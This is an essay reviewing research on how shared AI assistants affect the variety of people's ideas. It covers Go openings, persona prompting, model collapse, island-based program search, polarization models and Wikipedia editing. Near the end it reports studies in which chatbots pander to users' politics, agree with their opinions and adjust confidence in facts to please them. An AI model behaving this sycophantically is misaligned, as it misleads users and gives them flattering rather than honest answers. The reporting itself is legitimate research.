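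For most of the period before 1868, few people played Go at a high level, travel was slow, and Chinese and Japanese players had almost no contact. Players used a limited range of openings. Variety grew enormously as Japan industrialised and professional Go developed, especially in the early 1930s, when young players tried radically new openings. Most of these disappeared after the Second World War. Variety rose again to a peak around the early 1980s, when there were about half as many top players as there are now, then fell to low points in 1996 and 2012.

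This decline happened before AI could beat the best players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and variety rose moderately around that time. Professionals now study with similar programs. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo.

The decline coincided with a change in who played whom. Beheim used match records to identify groups who mostly played one another. After the war, variety was highest when there were many small groups and lower once players had merged into a few large ones, as travel became easier and online play arrived. Very small, isolated populations had also had little variety, so the pattern resembles the tree model, in which a moderate amount of division worked best. But this evidence comes from a single game, and wars and rule changes also affected how people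 opened. In particular, tournaments began compensating the second player with extra points, which changed how both players needed to start.

A connected community can drop an idea quickly. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the twentieth century, criticised a popular eighth move with a respectable record, and professionals soon stopped playing it. A shared assistant that gave every player the same verdict could have this effect on many moves at once.

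Losing variety did not necessarily make the openings worse. Later Go programs learned without any human games and arrived at many of the openings people already preferred. This suggests that people had converged partly because they had found good moves, which is how transient diversity is supposed to end. But Go players get unusually clear feedback, since every game has a winner, and people without such feedback could converge just as fully on something worse.

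### Getting variety from a shared model

Some of the narrowing comes from giving a model the same request every time. Wan and Kalman repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment but had GPT-4o write plots as ten invented people, including a comedy-loving technology enthusiast from the Caribbean. On a 100-point scale, the average similarity was 91 for plots from the original instruction, 87 for plots from the same persona, and 83 for plots from different personas. Stories by writers who could use a random selection of the personas' plots were no more alike than stories by people who worked alone, though with only 97 stories, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

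Deng and colleagues got a similar result with fitness products. Telling GPT-4o to answer as famous fitness entrepreneurs raised the number of combinations from 89 to 164. Random, ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208, the same as the human group. When the model also had to write short titles and make them more different from each other before developing the ideas, its ideas varied more than people's.

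This seems to conflict with Dong and Yakura's study, where the simulated writers also had personas but the best of the three models reached only 75 percent of the variety of people who worked without AI. The tasks were different, and the models may have scored lower on the embedding measure because their style was uniform. The personas in that study were also based on age, education and income, which are a weaker guide to what someone might think of than a career in ink chemistry.

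If variety in people's ideas comes more from their particular lives than from the broad categories they belong to, tailoring an assistant to a community is a weak way to increase it. Members of a Catholic community would all use the same Catholic-tailored assistant, so their ideas might differ more from other people's but no more from one another's. An assistant that drew on each user's own work and interests could produce more variety, even if everyone shared the same base model.

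Making a model more random is a poor way to make its ideas more varied. When Dong and Yakura raised the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, only one version went beyond the limit the others had reached, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish. Asking for originality works somewhat better. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but they could not show that the number of different ideas had grown.

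Mixing models can also help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared 18 open models and found that none gave the most varied answers to every question, so a service could gain variety by choosing a different model for each request. But adding people appears to help more than adding a second model. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that mixed people with Google's Gemini 2.5 found good solutions faster than groups of only people or only AI. Groups that mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 saw a similar benefit but did less well overall.

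The simplest remedy is for people to think of their own ideas before they ask for help, which requires no new model. They have little reason to do so if the assistant's suggestions are better than their own and they can't see the loss of variety. Developers could build some of the other remedies into a shared assistant for everyone, for example by adding varied personas to its hidden instructions, but the choice would then rest with a few companies.

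## Experiments that split one AI system into several

Shared assistants make people's ideas more alike, but splitting the assistants wouldn't necessarily produce more good ideas. Researchers have started to test splitting directly, mostly with simulations and small models, because they can't compare two otherwise identical societies, one with a single assistant and the other with ten.

### Advice that starts from the user's own work

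O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, simulated 100 researchers on a rugged landscape made with the NK model. Each researcher makes 20 yes-or-no choices about tools, beliefs and methods, and the value of each choice depends on five others. In each round, a researcher changes one choice at random, copies their most successful contact or asks an AI. The AI can advise on only four of the 20 choices, the same four for everyone.

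The shared AI gives researchers a top performer's settings for four choices. The personalized AI tries all 16 combinations of settings for those four choices alongside the researcher's other choices, and recommends the combination that helps that researcher most. Researchers follow advice only if it improves their results.

In one version of the simulation, the AI searches the literature, and researchers ask it instead of copying a contact. In the other, it analyses data, and they ask it instead of exploring on their own. Researchers spend only about a quarter of their rounds learning from others, so "frequent" use means much less in the literature version:

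| Version | Use of AI | Rounds spent asking the AI | Who has the personalized AI in the best community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Rare | 6% | Everyone |
| Literature search | Frequent | 19% | Half |
| Data analysis | Rare | 19% | Everyone, by a small margin |
| Data analysis | Frequent | 56% | Half |

The shared AI never performed best in the long run. In the literature version, it worked about as well as the personalized AI at the start, but the researchers' solutions quickly became alike and the community settled on a mediocre one. In the data version, the shared AI always performed worst.

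Frequent use hurts even with a personalized AI because the AI soon runs out of improvements to suggest. Once a researcher's four choices are the best possible match for the other 16, asking again wastes a turn until one of the others changes. When only half the community has the AI, everyone can copy its early improvements, and the people without it keep exploring.

This disadvantage depends on the simulation's assumption that asking an AI takes as long as trying something new. A real scientist can ask a question in a minute and still run the experiment that afternoon, so frequent use may do less harm in practice. The effect of frequent use also depends on the problem. When O'Brien and colleagues made each choice depend on ten others, frequent use of the personalized AI became an advantage.

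The comparison between the two AIs isn't quite fair either. The personalized AI can work out the value of combinations that nobody has tried, while the shared AI only passes on what somebody already does. Some of the personalized AI's apparent advantage may come from this ability rather than from personalization.

A "personalized" AI here is one that searches from the user's own position, whether or not it agrees with the user. It would tell the teacher in the earlier example, whose class scores 60 with rules, solitary work and drills, to change all three and reach 75. An assistant that a community had adjusted to fit its belief in rules and drills might instead suggest better drills. The simulation therefore supports assistants that know a user's work in detail, but offers little support for assistants that share a user's convictions. It also contains no separate communities, since all 100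 researchers belong to one network.

### When models train on one another's writing

Splitting could also affect the models themselves. Developers train new models partly on text from the web, some of it written by AI. Models trained repeatedly on the output of models can decline in quality, a problem called model collapse that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024.

Collapse works much like cultural drift. Suppose an idea appears in one passage in a thousand, and a model writes a thousand passages. Even if the model has learned exactly how common the idea is, there is a 37 percent chance that none of its passages will contain it. If none do, a model trained only on those passages can't learn the idea, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output.

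Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models resist collapse better than one. They started with identical copies of a small model and proceeded as follows:

1. They divided about 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies, and trained each copy on its share.
2. They gave each copy passages from its share and had it write a continuation of each one.
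3. They pooled all the continuations, shuffled them and dealt them out in equal shares for the next round of training.

They did this for ten rounds. The total amount of text stayed the same, so each of 16 models had a sixteenth as much to learn from as a single model. After every round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that they hadn't trained on. The measure is called perplexity:

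perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The single model did best at first because it had seen all the real text, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Sixteen models started badly and improved. Four models had the best average over all ten rounds, both with Meta's OPT-125M and with OpenAI's GPT-2. One model had the best average only for the first three rounds with OPT-125M and the first two with GPT-2. When Hodel and West continued to 20 rounds with OPT-125M, the best number of models rose above four.

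Making the models nearly three times as large strengthened the effect. A single larger model predicted real text better than a smaller one after the first round but collapsed more severely. The best number of models over ten rounds rose to 16, the most the researchers tried.

Their explanation is that a model benefits from a text only if the text is closer to real language than the model already is:

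gap = distance from training text to real text − distance from model to real text

Training helps when the gap is clearly negative and does damage when it is clearly positive. A model's own output contains its mistakes and nothing it hasn't already learned, so training on that output mainly reinforces the mistakes. Another model's output can contain something the first never learned. Once the text is poor enough to do damage, having less of it also helps, which is another advantage for models with small shares.

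Several further tests support the idea that exchange between different models matters. Two copies that trained on the same text still collapsed, so having more models isn't enough. Giving a single model less text didn't prevent collapse either. A fresh model learned about as much from the single model's output as from the combined output of the sixteen. This suggests that the sixteen models benefited from their combined text because most of it came from other models, not because the text was better in itself. Pairing an OPT model with a GPT-2 model also worked better than pairing two models of the same kind.

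The experiment supports having many models that learn from one another, and it suggests that cutting them off would remove the benefit. Hodel and West mixed all the models' output together in every round, so each model learned as much as it could from all the others. A closed community would resemble the lone model, which collapsed, but would have less text to learn from.

The researchers also divided the text at random. Random sixteenths of Wikipedia cover much the same subjects, but the writings of Catholics and of civil engineers differ in subject, style and belief. Models trained on different communities' writings might learn more from one another. They might also pass on errors that a whole community shares, whereas random division spreads such errors evenly among the models.

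In one small test, Hodel and West trained one model on each of two different collections of text, and a third model on both. From the first round, each specialized model predicted its own collection better than the third model did. This is some evidence that a specialized model serves its own community well, but a model can predict a community's writing perfectly and still repeat all its mistakes.

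Perplexity also measures how well models preserve old text. At best, nothing is lost in this experiment, and a model that wrote down a correct new idea would not score better for it. The study is about keeping ideas, as Henrich's was, and provides little evidence about producing them.

Finally, the models were tiny by current standards and trained almost entirely on AI text after the first round. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the AI text with real text in each round, the single model improved most and the differences shrank, although the best number of models hardly changed. Leading models have continued to improve while AI text has spread across the web, so developers have evidently avoided collapse so far.

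### Islands inside a single search

Engineers who use AI to search for better computer programs may split a system to get the best program for their money. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the search continues from the programs that score well. *EvoMaestro* (2026) explains that many systems divide the programs into groups called islands, which evolve separately, and occasionally move programs between them. The idea comes from biology, where isolated habitats help keep species distinct.

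Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), an early system of this kind, found new solutions to a well-known problem in combinatorics. It periodically reset its weakest islands. *FunFuzz* (2026) describes a gentler method for a system that looks for bugs in compilers. Every three hours, the system removes the lowest-scoring 30 percent of programs from each weak island and brings in programs from the strong ones.

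An island search resembles a set of communities whose assistants all run on the same base model. The same language model, or the same few, typically rewrites the programs on every island, and the islands differ mainly because they have separate histories.

Some tests have found that islands help a great deal. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that searches for useful ways to transform data, with a different family of methods on each island. Its developers removed one part of the system at a time. Merging the islands into one pool worsened results the most, because the search then concentrated on a few dominant methods. Stopping all exchange between islands worsened them less. Exchange helped most when it brought in related methods after an island had stopped improving, while programs from randomly chosen islands disrupted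 work that was going well.

The best number of islands depends on how much work there is to divide. *LLEMA* (2025) compared one, five and ten islands in a search for new materials, with a total of 250 steps. Five gave the best balance, since ten left each island only 25 steps. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), two islands did better than five at packing circles into a square, but five did better at a signal-processing task, although results varied considerably between runs.

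*Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) varied how often its system combined programs from different islands, from never to half the time, and results kept improving up to the highest rate. In the tree model, by contrast, fewer visits led to more complex ideas. One likely reason for the difference is that combining programs lets an island use another's ideas without abandoning its own.

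Most of these tests come from the people who built the systems. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They tried 30 search methods on three mathematical problems with four language models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. As a baseline, they had the model repeatedly try to improve the best program found so far.

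Researchers rebuilt OpenEvolve, a popular open-source system, by adding its features one at a time to a baseline. The complete version, which included islands (separate populations of programs), ranked last of all the methods. It had about a 3 percent chance of beating the baseline on a majority of the 12 combinations of problem and model. The method with the best record had a 91 percent chance. It usually tried to improve the best program so far, but 20 percent of the time it started from a randomly chosen earlier one. With 30 methods in the comparison, even this result could be luck.

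The complete OpenEvolve differs from the baseline in several ways, so the islands may not have caused the result. The searches were also short, at 160 to 1,600 outputs each, which left few outputs to divide among islands. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that islands help in general. *PACEvolve* (2026) provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. It got better average results with two islands than with one, but its single-island version already beat several rival systems that had two.

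In the best strategy Gupta and colleagues found, they started 12 searches with different methods, then kept the best five a quarter of the way through, the best two at the halfway point and the best one after three quarters. This scored 85.75 percent on average. Running five different methods to the end took the same amount of computing and scored 84.54 percent, while five runs of the baseline scored 84.35 percent. The gain is small, but it shows that transient diversity, meaning variety that is later dropped, can help on a fixed schedule.

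The schedule worked because a search's score halfway through was a good guide to its final score, with a correlation above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations. A tenth of the way through, the correlation ranged from zero to 0.47, so anyone who picked a winner then would often have been wrong. Communities that work on slow problems, such as how to raise children, may get no reliable results for decades, and they would have to tolerate variety for that long to benefit in the same way.

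Splitting learning programs into small groups can also help. In *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) gave groups of ten programs a task modelled on the Montpellier remedy game, in which they had to combine the results of two separate paths. The programs learned by trial and error and shared their experiences with their contacts. When they worked in pairs and sometimes visited other pairs, at least one program found the best solution in 65 percent of runs. When all ten shared with one another, none ever found it. Programs that shared nothing did worse than the visiting pairs, but the difference could have been due to chance. On a task with only one path, the programs found the solution under every arrangement.

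### A community of different models

An island search can also use several language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. The researchers noticed that a search with only the strongest models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker model. They suggest that the weaker model produced worse ideas on average, but different ones.

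This is encouraging for small communities that can afford only a modest model of their own, since even a weak model may contribute something. But on a harder problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate solutions by itself, so a community that relies on such a model alone may miss them.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues more broadly that scientific breakthroughs will come from communities of differing AI models, not from one extremely capable model. One example it gives is the history of stomach ulcers. Doctors long disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused them, and in 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. Nearly everyone stopped looking for a bacterial cause, but a few dissenters continued, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right. A single model that had read the 1954 study might have dropped the bacterial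 explanation for good.

They also argue that variety causes fewer problems among AI systems than among people. Human teams with different methods misunderstand and annoy one another, but models don't take offence. A community could include cautious models that check evidence and reckless ones that pursue long shots, so no single model would have to be both.

Singer and Garzino Demo write that developers can make models differ by making their output more random, giving them different roles, or building them differently and training them on different text. They think the last method creates the deepest differences, because a model that plays its own critic still has the same gaps in its knowledge. The persona experiments in the previous section suggest that roles can help more than this argument implies, at least for producing ideas. Roles are less likely to help find errors, since a persona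 can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The ulcer story is a good illustration but weak evidence, because people remember the dissenters who were right. Many more dissenters have spent their careers on ideas that were wrong, and a fair test would count them too.

The argument for using many models in science also doesn't require giving different communities different assistants. One company could run a team of very different models and offer its conclusions to everyone. A Catholic and an atheist would then both benefit from the team's variety. If each instead used an assistant tailored to their own community, they would get only one model's view. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on a single model, but it leaves open whether splitting assistants among communities is the right alternative.

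### Dividing the people and sharing the AI

Two simulations instead keep a single AI and change how people connect. In the first, from *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2025), 100 simulated people develop inventions step by step. Each person can invent the next step, copy it from their most successful contact or get it from an algorithm. The algorithm has access to every invention so far and recommends the most valuable one that the person is ready for. Inventing takes 10 units of effort, copying takes 5 and following the algorithm takes 1.

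People did best when they learned from both their contacts and the algorithm. Payoffs were highest when each person had only one contact on average and used the algorithm about 70 percent of the time. People with few contacts invent many different things, and the algorithm then spreads the best of these to everyone. When people relied on the algorithm completely, they invented fewer things and their payoffs fell.

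This suggests an arrangement in which people live and work in fairly separate communities but share an assistant that tells each community about the others' best ideas. The debate about tailored assistants tends to overlook this option. It would be harder to achieve in practice than in the simulation, where the algorithm is given the true value of every invention and has no biases, and everyone accepts its recommendations if they can spare the effort.

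Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, add AI to Henrich's model of skill. They assume that AI makes copying more accurate, which lowers α, but also makes people's results more alike, which lowers β. Someone who uses AI as a complement asks it for suggestions but does the work themselves, which lowers α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent in the first simulation. Someone who uses AI as a substitute lets it do most of the work, which halves both.

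We can put these reductions into Henrich's formula with the earlier example, where α is 7 and β is 1:

| Everyone's use of AI | Average learner's distance below the expert | Change per generation, 2,000 people | Change per generation, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| Complement | 5.1 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Substitute | 3.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

The second column shows why people choose to use AI as a substitute. Those who do end up closest to the expert, so others see them doing well and copy their habit. But their results vary less, so they rarely surpass the expert, and a population of 2,000 improves half as fast as it would with no AI. For the group of 200, using AI as a complement is enough to stop the decline.

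Variety matters more in larger populations. If AI reduces α by 20 percent in this example, it speeds up progress among 2,000 people as long as it reduces β by less than about 17 percent. Among a million people, the limit is about 10 percent. A narrowing of results that would be acceptable in a village could therefore do harm when an assistant has a billion users. These numbers follow from assumptions, and nobody has measured how much real assistants change α or β over generations.

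Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. At the start, one group had no AI, one had a few people who used it as a complement, and one had a few who used it as a substitute. In one run, where 85 percent of people's chances to copy a habit were within their own group, using AI as a complement became the most common habit in every group. Over many runs, complement use spread widely only when that share was above about 90 percent. When the groups mixed more, substitute use took over before the slower benefits of complement use had time to appear.

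Every group in the simulation uses the same AI, and the boundaries between groups protect a way of using it. A network of religious schools could get this protection without building its own model, by requiring pupils to attempt each problem before they ask ChatGPT. Zhong and colleagues recommend training different specialized models, but they didn't test that in their simulation.

### How much each study lets through

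The studies disagree about how much to divide, partly because they make very different assumptions about flow:

| Study | What the researchers divide or vary | What passes between people, groups or models |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Who gets AI advice, and whether it is personal | Solutions, from the most successful contact |
| Hodel and West | Training text | All output, mixed at random every round |
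| Island searches | Programs | Usually a few of the best programs |
| Czaplicka and colleagues | Links between people | Inventions, through contacts and one algorithm |
| Zhong and colleagues | People | Habits of using AI, while skills stay within each group |

None of these arrangements closely resembles a set of closed communities with their own assistants. When researchers compared some exchange between islands with none, some exchange worked better, although the advantage was uncertain for the learning programs. The best amount ranged from occasional exchange to combining programs from different islands half the time. It was probably higher when newcomers added to local work than when they replaced it.

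## Distrust between communities and the effect of tailored assistants

In most of the models and experiments so far, people adopt a better idea as soon as it reaches them. Real communities often doubt what they hear from one another. For example, a teacher in a religious school may dismiss a study of fractions because it comes from a secular university. The spread of ideas between communities therefore depends on trust as well as contact, and tailored assistants could change both.

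### How people can split while sharing all their evidence

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) starts from a dispute about Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. A short course of antibiotics usually cures it, but some doctors believe that the infection can persist and that patients then need antibiotics for much longer. Most doctors disagree. Both sides want patients to recover and can read the same studies, but the majority regard the doctors who favor longer treatment as quacks, and those doctors suspect their critics of serving industry. Allen Steere, who first identified the disease, received death threats from patients after he argued that doctors were diagnosing it too often.

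The model shows how a group can split like this even if everyone is honest, competent and aware of everyone else's results. As in Zollman's model, each scientist chooses between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that may be better or worse. A scientist's belief is the probability they give to the new treatment being better. Scientists with a belief above 0.5 use the new treatment and tell everyone how it went. Those with a belief below 0.5 use the old one, so they learn about the new treatment only from other people's reports.

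O'Connor and Weatherall then add distrust. Suppose that Ian reports a result, E, to Jill, who isn't sure that she can rely on it. She updates her belief with a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

new belief = P(H given E) × P′(E) + P(H given not E) × P′(not E)

H is the claim that the new treatment is better. P(H given E) is what Jill would believe if she were certain of Ian's result, and P(H given not E) is what she would believe if she were certain it was false. P′(E) is her confidence in the result after hearing his report, which depends on how far apart their beliefs are:

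P′(E) = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E))

Here P(E) is how likely she thought the result was beforehand, d is the distance between her belief and Ian's, and m sets how fast distrust grows with distance. If we put the second formula into the first, most of the terms cancel:

new belief = (1 − m × d) × belief with full trust + (m × d) × old belief

The further Jill's belief is from Ian's, the smaller the fraction of the way she moves towards what the evidence supports. If m is 2, she moves half of the way when their beliefs are 0.25 apart and ignores him when they are 0.5 or more apart.

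Suppose that Ian's belief is 60 percent, and that the new treatment works for either 60 or 40 percent of patients. He tries it on ten patients and it works for seven, which raises his belief to 88 percent. This is how his report affects two sceptics when m is 2:

| Sceptic's belief before | Belief if the sceptic trusted Ian fully | Actual new belief | Weight on Ian's next report |
|---|---|---|---|
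| 30% | 68% | 45% | 14% |
| 20% | 56% | 27% | None |

Both sceptics became more confident in the treatment, but Ian's confidence rose by more, so both now trust him less. A second result as good as the first would raise the milder sceptic's confidence to just over 50 percent, enough to start using the treatment. The other sceptic now ignores Ian's results and will stay at 27 percent unless a bad run lowers Ian's confidence. If they had trusted him fully, either would have tried the treatment after a single report.

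O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of two to 20 people in which everyone heard every result. Across all their settings, half of the runs ended in stable polarization, with some people more than 99 percent sure that the new treatment was better and the rest holding beliefs too different to listen to them. In 40 percent of runs everyone accepted the better treatment, and in 10 percent everyone gave it up. These figures depend on the settings they tried, but every run without distrust ended in agreement.

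Permanent division requires m above 1, because below that everyone keeps at least a little influence on everyone else. When m was exactly 1, agreement took two to three times as long as it did without distrust. This delay might be useful because it preserves transient diversity, but higher values of m left more people stuck with the worse treatment. Results were generally even worse when people treated an opponent's report as a reason to believe the opposite.

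Distrust is sometimes justified. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking, and scientists who took those results at face value would have reached wrong conclusions. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that, instead of judging people by their opinions, scientists could learn to doubt sources whose results persistently differ from most others. This is harder, but it needn't divide a community.

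The rule also makes the order of the evidence matter, which it wouldn't for an ideal reasoner. Suppose the milder sceptic hears of two separate results, one from a moderate at 60 percent and one from an enthusiast at 90 percent, each with seven successes in ten. If the moderate reports first, the sceptic ends up at 49 percent. If the enthusiast reports first, the sceptic ignores that report and ends up at 45 percent. This may be a flaw in the rule, but if people do reason this way, someone in the middle can help them take account of evidence from people whose views are further from their own. For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall propose that independent researchers review the evidence, in the hope that both sides would trust them.

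### Distrust that spreads to other subjects

An experiment suggests that people judge sources partly by their politics, even on a task unrelated to politics. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) had 97 Americans learn to tell "blaps" from other coloured shapes. They also saw how four other participants, who were really computer programs, answered questions about shapes and politics. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80 percent of political statements, and two on 20 percent. In each pair, one program classified 80 percent of the shapes correctly and the other 50 percent, no better than chance.

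Participants then chose whose answers to see, knowing that they could earn a bonus for doing well:

| Source | Share of choices | Rated skill with shapes, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, accurate | 33% | 75 |
| Similar politics, guessing | 30% | 69 |
| Different politics, accurate | 24% | 63 |
| Different politics, guessing | 13% | 56 |

People more often consulted a political ally who was guessing than an opponent who was usually right. This bias persisted even though they had seen the correct answers while learning about the sources. A second sample gave the same results.

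If distrust spreads like this outside the laboratory, communities that disagree about abortion may also stop learning from each other about fractions. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the polarization model to several questions. In the model, distrust over one question affects what people accept about the others, and people form factions that share views on unrelated subjects. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) simulated people who cared only about accuracy but had little information for judging their sources. A common way of judging sources was enough to cause polarization, and the problem was worse in larger networks.

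### Partisan groups that became more accurate

However, groups of like-minded people can also become more accurate, as Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola found in two online experiments with 2,240 people. They asked factual questions that tend to divide American voters, such as how unemployment changed under President Obama. Sloat explains in *Polarizing Echo Chambers Had an Unexpected Effect on Political Misinformation* that participants saw the average answer of other people in a group made up entirely of Republicans or entirely of Democrats, and could then revise their own. Their answers became 35 percent more accurate, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). The two parties' answers also became more similar, although neither party saw the other's.

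A group can improve in this way if its better-informed members change their answers less. Suppose the correct answer is 5 and four Republicans guess 5, 6, 9 and 12, which average 8. If all four move halfway towards 8, the average stays at 8 and their average error stays at 3. If the person who guessed 5 knows the answer and doesn't move, the average falls to about 7.6 and the average error to about 2.6. A Democratic group whose guesses were too low would move up for the same reason, so the two parties' guesses would get closer without any contact between them.

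This is good evidence that a closed community doesn't automatically become less accurate. But the participants had a reason to be accurate, and Becker cautions that groups who want to stir up controversy may behave differently. The participants also never had to accept anything from the other party, so the experiments don't test the kind of distrust in O'Connor and Weatherall's model.

Social influence may also affect groups of equals differently from groups that rely on one source. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Whether influence improved a crowd's answers depended on the combination of how much a few members dominated the network and how the first guesses were distributed. A community whose members all ask the same assistant has an extremely centralized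 network. If the assistant is confidently wrong, a member who knows better cannot move the average back toward the right answer.

How people express their views matters too. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, people judged whether news stories were true and then saw their peers' judgments. People across the political spectrum improved more often when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged yes-or-no answers. Saying "I'm 60 percent sure" shows others how much the speaker knows, which helps the better informed have more influence. An assistant could report its confidence this way if it had a good estimate of how often it was right.

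### Opponents who have to write one article

Wikipedia provides evidence about political opponents who work together. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied the editors of more than 230,000 English-language articles about politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) based on how much they had written in articles about American liberalism or conservatism. An article's polarization was the variance of its editors' scores, so it was highest when the editors were evenly split between the two extremes. A computer program gave each article one of six quality grades.

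More polarized teams wrote better articles, even after the researchers accounted for length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. One extra unit of polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.57 for politics, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science. Most teams differ by far less than a whole unit, which is the difference between a team with identical scores and one split evenly between −1 and +1. A more realistic increase of 0.1 would raise the odds by about a third for politics and by 6 or 7 percent for science.

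The discussions behind the articles suggest why mixed teams did well. Compared with the least polarized third of teams, the most polarized third covered a 5.6 percent narrower range of subjects but used a 23.4 percent more varied vocabulary. Polarized teams also argued at greater length, cited Wikipedia's rules more often and had fewer abusive outbursts.

The study is observational, so it can't rule out that good articles attract editors from both sides. The political scores are also rough. Among the 28 surveyed editors the researchers could compare, the scores correlated at only 0.35 with the party the editors said they supported. Still, the study shows that opponents can produce good work together when they have to agree on one text and share rules about what counts as a source.

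Separate encyclopedias would remove the need for communities to agree. Croatian and Serbian speakers can mostly understand each other but have separate Wikipedias, and a small group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian one for about a decade. Editors who objected had no colleagues across the border who could outvote the administrators. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the region's Wikipedias, treats political division among editors as a strength of the Serbian edition and relates this to the findings of Shi and colleagues. Tailored assistants could bring the same risk, because neither community would have to persuade the other before its assistant gave users its version.

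### Assistants that agree with whoever is asking

Shared assistants don't give everyone the same answers either. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested how far models adapt to a user's politics. They gave 21 models 56 pairs of opposed statements about Brazilian politics, one left-wing and one right-wing in each pair. The models rated every statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), either with no information about the user or after being told in one sentence that the user identified with the left or with the right.

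The researchers used 47,376 answers to score the models from −4 (complete agreement with the left) to +4 (complete agreement with the right). Without information about the user, 20 of the 21 models scored below zero. With it, every model moved towards the user's side. Most moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones, and the great majority crossed from the left half of the scale to the right half. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models.

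*Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shifted least, while Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano shifted most. Models shifted most on the economy and public security, and least on corruption and democratic institutions. Larger models were no steadier than smaller ones.

The test was artificial because the models had to choose one of five ratings and could not explain the arguments on each side. La Banca reports that the models leave out facts that conflict with the user's views, but a test that allows no explanation can't show this. Also, AI models wrote the statements, so the two sides of a pair may not have been equally persuasive.

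*AI Pandering* (2026) studied more realistic conversations, in which AI-simulated users with different politics talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the simulated users' initial views in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

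Chatbots have tended to agree with their users for years. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, found that five older chatbots were on average three times as likely to agree with an opinion as to disagree. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that models learn this habit, known as sycophancy, from training on people's preferences. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will make agreement more common.

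A community can therefore get its own answers from a model that everyone shares. This makes a model monoculture less uniform than it looks, but it probably doesn't help discovery. Two users who each hear their own opinions repeated have different beliefs, but neither has learned anything from the other or from the assistant.

An assistant can flatter people and still moderate their views. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* describes an analysis for the Financial Times by John Burn-Murdoch, who compared chatbots with tens of thousands of people's answers about policy and society. He found that every major chatbot nudged users towards moderate views, with Grok pulling towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. On the Brazilian scale, a flattering model might shift from −1 to +2 when it talks to a user at +4, but it would still be two points more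 moderate than the user. An assistant that a community built to match its own views at +4 would not pull that user towards the centre.

### What slanted and flattering assistants do to people

Several randomized experiments suggest that chatbots' answers affect what people think. Researchers at the University of Washington had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from either ordinary ChatGPT or a version with a liberal or conservative slant. Members of both parties who used a slanted chatbot were more likely to lean in its direction than people who used the ordinary one. Party loyalty did not stop Republicans from learning from a liberal chatbot, which is more encouraging for the flow of ideas between communities than the experiment with blaps.

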